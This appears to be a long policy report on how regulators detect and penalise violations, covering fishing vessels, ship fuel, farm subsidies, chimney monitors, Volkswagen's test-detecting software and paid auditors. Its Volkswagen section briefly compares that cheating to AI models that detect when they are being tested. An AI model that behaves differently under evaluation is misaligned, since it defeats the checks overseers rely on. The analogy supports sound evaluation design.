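| Main measure | Vessels per square kilometre | Share of areas with any vessel |
| Main result | One vessel per 20,000 square kilometres | Vessels in 47% of areas |
| Radar detections missing from AIS | Almost 90% | 67% |

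The findings contrast mainly because the studies looked at different places. Raynor and colleagues started with 1,380 areas where industrial fishing is illegal and based their density estimate on the 455 with the most frequent radar images, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*. Seguin and colleagues included many areas where industrial fishing is allowed, and a boat fishing there isn't breaking any rule. Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas* puts their sample at 6,021 areas, although Seguin and Mouillot's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* gives only "more than 3,000".

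Vessel density is a better guide to how much fishing takes place than the share of protected areas with at least one detection. At one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, a reserve of 200 square kilometres would contain a vessel in about one image out of 100. After 100 images, it would probably have had at least one detection and would count as an area with fishing. Of the 455 strictly protected areas, 75% had at least one detection in five years, so the same data can support a headline about rare poaching or one about widespread intrusion. Seguin and colleagues found a lower share, 47%, among areas of all kinds, but the periods and samples differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

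Seguin and colleagues also report that the share of detected vessels missing from AIS was highest, at 80%, in the strictest management category. The figure does not mean that 80% of those areas had fishing. A high share is unsurprising where fishing is banned, because a captain who intends to break the rules has good reason not to broadcast.

Neither study shows that bans keep boats away. Governments may have put many strict reserves in places where few people wanted to fish. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its official category did, and Raynor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of location. Comparing changes in fishing before and after a ban with changes in similar unprotected waters would be more informative.

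A vessel in a protected area may also just be passing through. Seguin and Mouillot say their team checked this by comparing radar detections in each area with the hours of fishing estimated from AIS, and found a strong correlation. That supports using radar to estimate total fishing, but it wouldn't prove that a particular vessel was fishing.

### From a detection to a fine

AIS identifies a ship only if its crew cooperates. Radar can detect the ship either way, but it provides only a position, a time and an approximate length. To punish the owner of a ship detected only by radar, the authorities usually have to reach it while it is still there or identify it when it comes into port.

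Patrols can collect much stronger evidence than satellites. In 2017 authorities caught a Chinese vessel in the Galápagos Marine Reserve with 300 tons of marine life on board, including 6,000 dead sharks, and the crew faced heavy fines and prison, according to National Fisherman's *How satellites and AI track illegal fishing in protected oceans*. Argentina's coast guard seized the *Oyang 77* for illegal fishing after it had switched off its AIS nine times beside the country's exclusive economic zone. The gaps in transmission made the ship look suspicious, but Argentina charged it with fishing in its waters, not with turning off its AIS.

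Tracking data can also start a case without a patrol. Oceana, an ocean conservation group, used Global Fishing Watch's data to identify two Spanish ships whose AIS signals had repeatedly disappeared off West Africa for days at a time over several months. Crews may briefly turn off AIS if they fear an attack, but these gaps were much longer. Nautilus reports that the finding led to fines, even though the gaps were not conclusive evidence of wrongdoing.

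Such cases are easier to bring where the law requires a transponder to stay on, because the gap is then an offence and nobody has to prove what the ship did during it. Regulators who required AI chips to report their activity would also have to decide whether to punish a failure to report. They would need exceptions for genuine faults and a way to check claims of a fault. Stop Illegal Fishing recommends carrying both AIS and VMS partly because two trackers are less likely to fail together, which makes a claimed breakdown less believable.

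The rules at sea are often too inconsistent for this approach. Requirements to use AIS vary by region, flag state and vessel size, so Welch and colleagues could not say which of their 55,368 suspected cases were illegal. Coastal states also sell or grant fishing rights to foreign fleets under agreements that they often keep secret. An outsider who sees a foreign trawler in West African waters may be unable to tell whether it has permission to fish there.

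Cases can also stall in port. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty meant to stop foreign vessels from landing illegally caught fish, officials can inspect a suspicious ship. But they need to know where it has been, and the flag state may hold the only reliable record of its movements. ISSF's *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems* (2022) finds that, of the regional organisations it compares that manage shared fish stocks, only two receive VMS reports at the same time as the flag state. If the port state and the flag state have no arrangement to share data, port officials may have little more than the captain's logbook.

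The flag state can act against its own ships wherever they are, but it may have little interest in penalising a fleet that pays it registration fees or supplies its markets. Owners can also move a ship to another country's register, which is a common practice. Global Seafood Alliance's *Study synthesizes more than 100 billion GPS positions from 200,000 vessels* describes research that maps these moves. Hidden ownership makes it even harder to penalise whoever profits from the catch. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Message from the CEO*, the OECD has adopted a recommendation on ending government support for illegal fishing, and it calls for more openness about who owns vessels.

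Norway has proposed a binding global agreement that would require tracking systems on fishing vessels and make governments share the data with each other. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's fisheries committee responded by agreeing to a study. Global Fishing Watch wants any agreement to also make the tracks public when vessels fish outside their own country's waters. Either version would help port officials whose requests for data now go unanswered, but neither would identify an unlicensed boat that carries no tracker.

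## Ship fuel and farm subsidies in Europe, where a remote signal only triggers a check

Aircraft and drones can measure the sulphur in a ship's exhaust, but European authorities don't fine anyone until an inspector has collected evidence on board. In Brazil, by contrast, Ibama can embargo land based on an image. The EU is similarly cautious when it checks farm subsidy claims by satellite, and farmers can often correct a mistaken claim before they lose any money. This caution protects people from faulty readings but lets many violations go unpunished. Only about one in five of Belgium's sulphur alerts led to a confirmed violation, and more than half never led to an inspection.

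### Measuring fuel from its smoke

Sulphur in ship fuel burns to form sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. Since 2015, ships in the North Sea and the Baltic have had to use fuel with at most 0.1% sulphur or clean their exhaust to an equivalent standard. The limit in most other waters has been 0.5% since 2020. Cleaner fuel costs more, so operators can save money by switching to it late when their ships enter the stricter zone.

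The concentration of sulphur dioxide in a plume says little by itself, because the smoke thins as it mixes with air. But carbon dioxide from the same funnel thins at the same rate, so the ratio between the two gases still reflects the fuel. Van Roy and Scheldeman (2024), in *Consolidation Ship Emission Monitoring over the North Sea*, give the formula that Belgium uses:

**Sulphur in fuel (%) = 0.232 × extra sulphur dioxide (parts per billion) ÷ extra carbon dioxide (parts per million)**

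"Extra" means above the level in the surrounding air, added up over the whole pass through the plume. The 0.232 is the weight of a sulphur atom relative to a carbon atom (about 2.67), multiplied by the share of carbon in marine fuel (87%) and adjusted for the units. If a plume adds an average of 20 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 17.2 parts per billion of sulphur dioxide, the fuel contains about 0.2% sulphur, twice the limit.

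Belgium has flown such a sensor, known as a sniffer, on its coastguard aircraft since 2015. Software uses the wind and the ship's AIS signal to predict where the plume will be, and the pilots fly through it 100–500 metres from the ship. An aircraft can check 10 to 15 ships an hour, while a port inspector checks about one a day, according to Euronews (2021).

The sensor can understate a ship's sulphur emissions, because part of the sulphur leaves the funnel in forms that it doesn't measure and moisture can remove more. During a rainy campaign off Brittany in September 2025, the Belgian aircraft found only four sulphur violations among 167 ships, and the Institute of Natural Sciences' *North Sea aerial surveillance in 2025* says the weather probably explains the low number. The sensor can also overstate emissions, because nitric oxide and unburned fuel vapours can register as sulphur dioxide.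 Belgium largely fixed this second problem with new equipment in 2020.

### The margin before a flag

A reading of 0.11% could easily come from a ship that is within the limit, so the Belgian team flags a ship only if the reading exceeds 0.1% by a margin. Van Roy, Merveille and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Belgian Airborne Sniffer Measurements in the MARPOL Annex VI Enforcement Chain*, describe three levels of alert:

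| Flag | Confidence level | Reading required since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 68% | 0.13% |
| Orange | 95% | 0.20% |
| Red | 99% | 0.30% |

The team assumes an uncertainty of 25% in the reading. The thresholds are close to the lowest readings that would still reach 0.1% after subtracting a margin for that uncertainty. For an orange flag, the calculation is 0.20 × (1 − 1.96 × 0.25) ≈ 0.10, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence.

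Denmark's early aircraft measurements needed a similar margin. *Surveillance of Sulfur Emissions from Ships in Danish Waters* reports that the sniffer read 0.045 percentage points too low on average and had a typical random error of 0.05 points. Only ships with at least 0.2% sulphur in their fuel could trigger an alert at 95% confidence. A ship burning fuel with 0.15% sulphur was breaking the law but usually would not have triggered an alert.

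Van Roy and colleagues tested the Belgian margin by comparing aircraft readings with 51 fuel samples and 56 records from ships' onboard instruments. They found an overall deviation of 9%, but typical differences of 16% to 23% when they grouped the readings by sulphur level, so the 25% margin looks sensible. They found no error large enough to cause a false alert. But they left out fuel samples taken too long after the flight, and most of the onboard records came from four shipping companies that had volunteered them. The test is therefore better evidence of the sensor's accuracy than of how often alerts are right in practice.

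### The sample that decides the case

After a flight, the Belgian team reports suspicious ships to port inspectors and enters the readings in Thetis-EU, a database that all EU countries can consult. At the time of the study, Thetis-EU did not warn a port that a suspicious ship was on its way, so inspectors had to check the database themselves.

A Belgian inspector takes a litre of fuel from a point near the main engine and divides it between bottles. One goes to an accredited laboratory, another serves as a reserve, and a third stays on board so that the owner can have it tested independently. If the laboratory finds more than 0.15% sulphur, the inspector files a formal report and the transport ministry can impose a fine. The owner can challenge the fine in court and doesn't have to pay while the case is pending.

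Between 2016 and 2022, the aircraft measured 6,961 ships and flagged about 6% of them. Van Roy and colleagues traced what happened to 365 alerts:

| | Ships bound for Belgian ports | Ships bound for other EU ports |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 122 | 243 |
| Alerts followed by an inspection | 83 (68%) | 88 (36%) |
| Inspections that confirmed the alert | 39% | 48% |

Overall, inspectors confirmed 43% of the alerts they followed up, using a threshold of 0.11%. The researchers compare this with a violation rate of about 3% among ships picked at random, which would make an inspection prompted by an alert about fourteen times as likely to find a violation as a random one. However, the 3% comes from an earlier European project that covered different ships and years.

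Belgium's own fuel samples give a less dramatic comparison. Among ships that inspectors sampled without an alert, 6% had more than 0.15% sulphur in their fuel, compared with 38% of those sampled after one. Inspectors don't choose ships at random, however. They often sample ships with suspicious paperwork or previous problems, so the sixfold difference measures the aircraft against the inspectors' own judgement. (The researchers also report a rate of 84% after an alert at the 0.11% threshold, but that conflicts with their figure of 43%.)

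An unconfirmed alert may still have been correct. On average, 49 days passed between an alert and the inspection, by which time the ship might have burned the illegal fuel or switched to a legal one. When inspectors confirmed a violation, the median delay was two days. Even if every unconfirmed alert had been wrong, the aircraft would have flagged only about 4% of compliant ships. But because so few ships broke the rules, that would be enough to make most alerts false.

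Few alerts ended in a penalty. Of the 122 that concerned ships bound for Belgian ports, 12 led to a formal report. Some ships had sulphur levels between 0.1% and 0.15%, which Belgium does not punish. Inspectors dropped one confirmed case because the reserve sample was contaminated. Nobody appealed against a fine during the period, which suggests the evidence was strong in the cases that led to fines.

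### What the checks cost

Van Roy and colleagues also compared the cost of checking a ship by different methods:

| Method | Ships checked per hour | Cost per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed station on shore or a bridge | 1.85 | €20–25 |
| Aircraft, measuring sulphur only | 12.8 | €122–188 |
| Helicopter | 10 | €380 |
| Port inspection | 0.6 | €550 |
| Drone | 0.8 | €3,923 |

Fixed stations, such as the one on Denmark's Great Belt Bridge, can run for thousands of hours a year, but they can only monitor ships that pass nearby in the right wind. The drone figure comes from early flights in French waters, and a later European project estimated €700–1,000. Drones appeal to governments mainly because the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) doesn't charge for the flights.

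EMSA began offering drones in 2017, and its *Facts & Figures 2025* lists 371 days of emissions monitoring in 2025. During a campaign at Gibraltar, a drone flagged 27 of 294 ships. EMSA noted that a flag helps ports choose which ships to inspect but doesn't confirm a violation.

A cheap remote reading can lower the cost of finding each violation, even though an expensive inspection has to follow. Van Roy and colleagues calculate that random fuel inspections in Belgium would cost €20,000 for each violation found, compared with €9,622 if a third of inspections followed an aircraft alert. Using the alerts would cost more in total, about €170,000 a year instead of €119,000, but would find about three times as many violations. The calculation assumes that inspectors follow up every alert, which they have never managed to do.

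EU rules also let a country cut its required number of fuel samples by up to half if it uses remote sensing. For Belgium, this lowers the minimum from 220 samples a year to 110. Belgium has taken slightly more than 110, but a government that used the aircraft mainly to cut inspections would lose the staff who turn alerts into penalties.

It is unclear how much the flights deter violations. A 2016 study, reported in Focus on Belgium's *Belgium, a pioneer in the fight against sulphur emissions from marine vessels*, found that nearly 10% of ships off Belgium were suspicious. The share has fallen to about 3% in recent years, though better sensors may explain part of the fall. In Denmark, ships had seemed to adapt to regular surveillance, but violations rose in 2022 after the war in Ukraine doubled the price of low-sulphur fuel. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Airborne Monitoring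 of Sulphur Emissions from ships in Danish waters* (2023) suggests that the price could be the reason. If so, the risk of detection no longer deterred some captains once low-sulphur fuel became more expensive.

### When the inspection is weaker than the signal

Ships with scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust, may legally burn high-sulphur fuel as long as the scrubber works, so a fuel sample can't always show whether they comply. These ships made up 21% of those the Belgian aircraft measured between 2020 and 2022 but 59% of those it flagged. All 12 ships with readings above 0.5% had scrubbers.

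An inspector has to search the scrubber's logs to confirm one of these alerts, and the search takes a long time. The logs sometimes show legal values or only a brief fault. In one confirmed case, the owner escaped a fine by showing that the company had taken proper care. The logs also come from the ship's own instruments, so the aircraft's evidence may be more independent.

The problem is worse for nitrogen oxides, another pollutant that the aircraft measures. International rules limit these emissions but give port inspectors no practical way to test them on a ship. Belgian inspectors followed up two of the 35 alerts between 2020 and 2022. They looked at the ships' certificates but could confirm neither alert, and nobody has paid a fine. A regulator that flagged a data centre for its electricity use would face the same difficulty if no inspection could establish what the chips had been used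 for.

Van Roy and colleagues want aircraft readings to count as legal evidence on their own. They run the programme, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument is strong for scrubbers and nitrogen oxides, where waiting for a port inspection adds little. For ordinary fuel cases, the fuel sample is still better evidence, because the owner can have the spare bottle tested but can't repeat a measurement of smoke that has blown away. Several passes through the same plume would make the reading more reliable, but the owner still couldn't repeat it.

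### Satellite checks on farm subsidies

The EU pays most farm subsidies by the hectare. Such payments made up almost 80% of EU spending on agriculture and rural development in 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors. Farmers mark their fields on a digital map each year and declare what they grow there. National paying agencies traditionally checked a sample of farms, often about 5%, by visiting them or studying aerial and satellite images. The images were sharp enough to measure a field but too infrequent to show whether the farmer had harvested it.

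Europe's Sentinel satellites have provided frequent, free images since 2017. Paying agencies could use them from 2018 to check every claim for certain subsidies, and since 2023 each EU country has had to run an Area Monitoring System. Software tracks each field through the season and compares it with the farmer's declaration. Mowing causes a sudden drop in greenness, for example, and ploughing exposes bare soil. If a farmer claims a payment for a mown meadow and the greenness never drops, the software flags the field.

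A mismatch doesn't lead directly to a penalty. The agency can warn the farmer, who may correct or withdraw the claim for that field before a national deadline, or mow the field if the mowing date hasn't passed. The farmer can also dispute the result, often by sending a photograph that records where and when it was taken. Agencies can be lenient at this stage because they haven't yet paid the subsidy. If the farmer does nothing and the agency establishes a breach, it can reduce the payment and, in some cases, add a penalty.

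Some fields remain unclear. Clouds may hide the important weeks, and a strip 20 metres wide is only two pixels across in a Sentinel-2 image, so its signal mixes with that of the neighbouring fields. The agency can then ask for a photograph, consult a sharper image or send an inspector. Sinergise's web page *Area Monitoring Service* says Sentinel images aren't detailed enough to support strict penalties, which is more credible because the company sells such monitoring.

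Checking every field can deter farmers from claiming too much and backing down only if caught, even when they can correct claims without penalty. Suppose a farmer falsely claims €1,000. If inspectors visit 5% of farms and charge a €1,000 penalty on top of refusing the claim, the farmer gains €900 on average. If satellites detect 90% of false claims and the farmer can withdraw them without penalty, the average gain is only €100. These numbers are invented, and satellite checks don't have this advantage for rules that satellites can't check.

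Satellites can't check compliance with many environmental rules. They can distinguish maize from grass but can't measure how much pesticide a farmer has sprayed. The European Court of Auditors found that countries had been slower to use the new technology for environmental and climate requirements than for area payments, and that several obstacles were holding back its wider use. The European Commission says that uptake then doubled in 2021, passing a target of 10% of farmland by 2022.

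EU law now requires each country to assess the quality of its monitoring system every year and correct any weaknesses. Such an assessment has to include fields that the software approved as well as those it flagged, since a farmer who was wrongly paid has no reason to complain.

Warnings also work better for mistakes than for fraud. A farmer who has drawn a boundary badly will probably fix it, while someone committing fraud learns which false claims the satellites can detect. The European Court of Auditors' 2022 *Special report* on fraud in farm spending urged the Commission to do more to promote new technology for preventing and detecting it. But an image can't show whether the person claiming the subsidy has any right to the land, so agencies still need staff to check leases and ownership records.

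## Monitors, tests and auditors that the polluter can influence

Satellites and patrol aircraft take measurements without the polluter's help. Regulators also rely on evidence that the polluter can influence, such as readings from instruments in a factory's chimney, tests whose dates or conditions the company knows in advance, and reports by auditors the company pays. This evidence can be far more detailed than a satellite image. Researchers have tested its reliability by comparing it with measurements that the polluter couldn't influence or didn't expect.

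### Chimney monitors in China

Continuous emissions monitors are instruments fixed in chimneys that report pollution around the clock. In 2007, China's environment ministry began requiring certain large polluters to install them, and 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites from the end of 2013.

On 1 July 2014, tighter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect for existing coal-fired power plants in China. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas to 200 in most of the country and to 50 in "key regions", heavily polluted and populous areas such as greater Beijing and the Yangtze River Delta.

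Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared coal plants' emissions reports with satellite readings. They collected monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces between November 2013 and July 2016. The satellite readings came from a NASA instrument that measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air below it. The instrument can't separate neighbouring chimneys, so they kept only the 35 plants that accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

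| | Limit cut to 200 | Limit cut to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the plants' own readings | −32.5% | −50.9% |
| Change in the satellite readings | −20.8% | +0.4% |
| Monthly observations | 711 | 190 |

(These percentages come from logarithms, which exaggerate large falls. The 50.9% is an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

The satellite should show a smaller fall than the chimney monitors because it also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources. Among plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, both measures fell by about 27% in the regions with the milder limit. In the key regions, the plants reported the largest reductions but the satellite showed none.

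Some plants may have falsified their readings or left out the worst ones. Penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so managers facing an expensive upgrade had a reason to cheat. Plants also sometimes had gaps in their data, lasting 19 days on average, during which they said their pollution controls weren't working properly. In the key regions, their reported compliance improved greatly after these gaps. Repairs could explain the improvement, but reported compliance changed little after similar gaps elsewhere.

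A plant could also have produced the same pattern without altering any readings, by shifting production to unmonitored boilers. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that nearby factories had increased their emissions enough to hide a real reduction.

Plants probably did not make up all their data, since managers inventing numbers would presumably have chosen ones that met the new limit. Plants in the key regions reported an average of about 65 milligrams after the deadline, and only around half of their hourly readings met the limit.

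The sample from the key regions is also small, probably seven or eight plants. The 95% confidence interval for the satellite estimate is from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 20%, so a real reduction nearly as large as the one elsewhere is possible. But if the satellite had detected the same share of the reported fall as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of about 33%, well outside that range. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the monitor data overstated the improvement, but it can't show which plants were responsible or how they did it.

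### Air monitors with a published timetable

A polluter that doesn't control the instrument can still influence the result if it knows when the instrument will be running. In the United States, the EPA uses local air monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits on particulate matter, which is fine dust and soot. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can eventually lose federal approval for highway projects.

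Most of these monitors collect particles on a filter, which staff have to retrieve and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. Many sites therefore sampled every sixth day, on dates the agency published before the year began.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study pollution on the five days in every six when the monitors were not sampling. MODIS, the instrument behind Brazil's original deforestation alerts, also measures haze. Zou compared its daily readings around 1,193 sites with the monitoring calendar for 2001–13. Neither weather nor working hours should follow a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days probably came from people responding to the schedule.

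Haze was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, and did not differ significantly among the unmonitored days. The gap did not appear around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule but with no legal limit to meet.

Zou also looked at 490 cases in which a six-day site closed. Before closure, the air there was about 2.1% dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Afterwards the gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the dates when the monitor would have been running. This suggests people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to the days in between.

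The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it was much larger when a county was at risk of exceeding the annual limit, which was then 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. After a month above that level, the gap exceeded 7%. If a gap of 7% lasted all year, a county with a true average of 15.5 would record about 14.6 and appear to comply. Zou found no gap after months with much cleaner air.

Local governments were probably involved, since the local agencies that monitor the air have last month's readings and factories usually don't. These agencies can also issue public warnings that urge people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The roughly 100 extra warnings are too few to explain most of the gap, but their timing is hard to explain innocently.

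Some factories may have responded too. Large gaps were more common in counties where wood-product manufacturers employed a high share of workers. These factories ran at about 60% of capacity, so they could move production between days more easily than a coal plant running around the clock. This is only a correlation, and Zou had no data on what individual factories did.

Much of this behaviour may have been legal. A city that asks residents to leave their cars at home on a sampling day breaks no rule, but the EPA still gets a misleading picture of pollution on the five days between samples.

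More frequent sampling seems to help. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found a significant gap around the sites that were far from a daily monitor. Randomizing the dates might not solve the problem, because staff have to prepare for each sample, and if the EPA gave local agencies the dates in advance, local polluters might learn them too. Instruments that run continuously avoid this problem as long as they are left on.

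Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped working when local governments expected bad air. They began with a Jersey City monitor that people suspected officials of shutting down during the 2013 "Bridgegate" traffic jam. It collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. As with fishing vessels that turn off their transponders, the pattern is suspicious, but any single gap could be a genuine fault.

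### Volkswagen's laboratory tests

Volkswagen's cars could recognise an emissions test, so the company didn't need to know its date. US regulators relied largely on laboratory tests to approve new models. In these tests, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. The fixed procedure allows a fair comparison between models, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what a test will look like.

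Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's formal notice to the company in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody needs to steer. When the conditions matched a test, the software kept the controls on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, fully on. In normal driving it reduced those controls, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

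In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University who were not looking for fraud fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so the standard was achievable in real use. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them in a laboratory, which made a broken part an unlikely explanation.

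The road tests showed a large discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave a proper explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had designed the software to detect tests. About 480,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide had software of this kind.

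In both this case and Zou's data, pollution was at its normal level when unmonitored, and the official measurements recorded a temporary improvement. Road tests make this kind of cheating harder because they have no fixed procedure for the car to detect. Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem when a model can detect that it is being tested.

### Auditors whom the factory pays

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. The regulator certified each audit team and could bar any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more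 than three years in a row.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system, which differed from the usual one in four ways:

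- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

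Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the usual system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a recheck. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
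| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while rechecks showed that 59% did. The auditors also missed many very low readings. They seem to have written down an unremarkable, legal number whether the plant was dirty or clean.

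The reform greatly reduced false reports but did not end them. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators creates a similar conflict of interest.

The design doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most. Plants in the reformed group had randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would be weak without the others. For instance, a higher fee gives an auditor no reason to be honest if nobody checks, and rechecks may not help much if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor.

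Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed group had been falling but jumped when the bonuses began, while those in the other group stayed flat. This evidence is weaker than the results of the experiment as a whole, because every plant in the reformed group got the new pay rule at the same time, and something else that happened at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

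The researchers also measured pollution about six months after the last audits and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

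The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its toughest penalties for them. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore barely raised the risk of a tough penalty for a plant slightly over the limit.

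The experiment left two weaknesses in place. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for that day. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of plants in the reformed group submitted no audit, roughly the same share as under the usual system. The colleges that did the rechecks might also eventually start colluding with the auditors, which a two-year study would be unlikely to reveal.

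### Monitors with automatic fines in Surat

A few years later, some of the same researchers helped Gujarat set up a system around continuous monitors. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* that, in an earlier randomised trial, installing monitors did not by itself lead plants to reduce their emissions. The regulator could use the readings to decide where to send inspectors, but existing rules allowed it to penalise a plant only on the basis of samples collected in person.

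In 2019, the regulator launched a market for particulate emissions in Surat, which gave the readings financial consequences. All 318 plants in the study, most of them textile factories that burned coal or lignite, had to install monitors. The researchers randomly placed 162 of them in the market and left the other 156 under the old rules.

Each plant in the market needed one permit for every kilogram of particulates it emitted. The regulator gave out 80% of the permits for free and auctioned the rest, and plants could then trade them. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply had a reason to do so and sell its spare permits to one that couldn't. After each period of four to six weeks, plants had a week to buy any permits they still needed. The regulator then compared each plant's permits with its emissions and fined it for any shortfall:

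**Fine = 2 × maximum permit price × (emissions − permits held)**

The maximum permit price was 100 rupees per kilogram. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456. It owed a fine of 652,000 rupees for the 3,260-kilogram shortfall, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. Plants had to pay a deposit from which the regulator could deduct fines. This plant hadn't paid its deposit, so the regulator closed it for two weeks, until it paid both the deposit and the fine.

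A plant couldn't save money by switching off its monitor, because the regulator replaced missing readings with estimates that became less favourable to the plant as more data went missing. Throughout the study, plants in the market reported more consistently than plants outside it. The rule could be unfair, since it made no exception for power cuts or faulty equipment. After India's COVID-19 lockdown, it assigned high emissions to plants that had not yet reopened, and the regulator had to give them extra permits.

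Over the ten periods, plants held enough permits 99% of the time, or 97% without those extra permits. Before the market opened, only 66% of these plants met the old limit on the concentration of particulates in their exhaust. But the permit figures and the 66% measure compliance with different obligations, and a plant can comply by buying permits without polluting less.

The comparison with plants outside the market is more informative. Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. The monitors can't explain this difference, since both groups had them. But the market combined automatic fines, trading and a cap on total emissions. The regulator lowered the cap from 280 to 170 tonnes a month after seeing how cheaply plants could comply. The experiment can't separate the effects of the fines, trading and cap, and a stricter cap accounts for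 some of the reduction.

The estimate also depends on readings from the plants' own monitors, and plants in the market had more reason to tamper with them than plants outside it. A satellite comparison like the one in China would not help much, because the plants were only 11 kilometres apart on average and the two groups were mixed together. Surprise samples taken by hand at both groups would be a better check. Greenstone and colleagues also had an interest in the market's success, because they helped design it and belonged to the committee that supervised it.

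Still, plants in Surat probably had less to gain from false readings than plants in China's key regions. Permits traded for 5 to 16 rupees per kilogram, so hiding 100 kilograms of emissions would have saved a Surat plant only about $7 to $22. A Chinese plant far above the new limit might have needed expensive equipment to comply, while the penalty for false data was comparatively low. Missing data also cost a Surat plant money, and fines for small violations were low enough for the regulator to impose every time. Under Gujarat's old system, the main threats were closure and disconnection, which the regulator used rarely and unpredictably.

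The monitoring took years to build. The researchers proposed the idea to Indian regulators in 2010, and India had no technical standards for the monitors until 2013. Gujarat is now introducing a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

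## US court rulings on aerial photographs, drones and vessel trackers

Gujarat's regulator could order factories to install monitors and fine them based on the readings. In the United States, a business facing such an order can ask a court to block it as an unconstitutional search. Companies and homeowners have made the same objection to photographs taken from the air. The Supreme Court has let regulators photograph a factory from an aircraft, but appeals courts have reached opposite results on rules requiring boats to carry trackers.

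### The rule against unreasonable searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). It covers business premises as well as homes. It restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a private group from studying satellite images. Officials normally need a warrant, which is a judge's permission to search a particular place. To get one, they must show good reason to expect evidence there.

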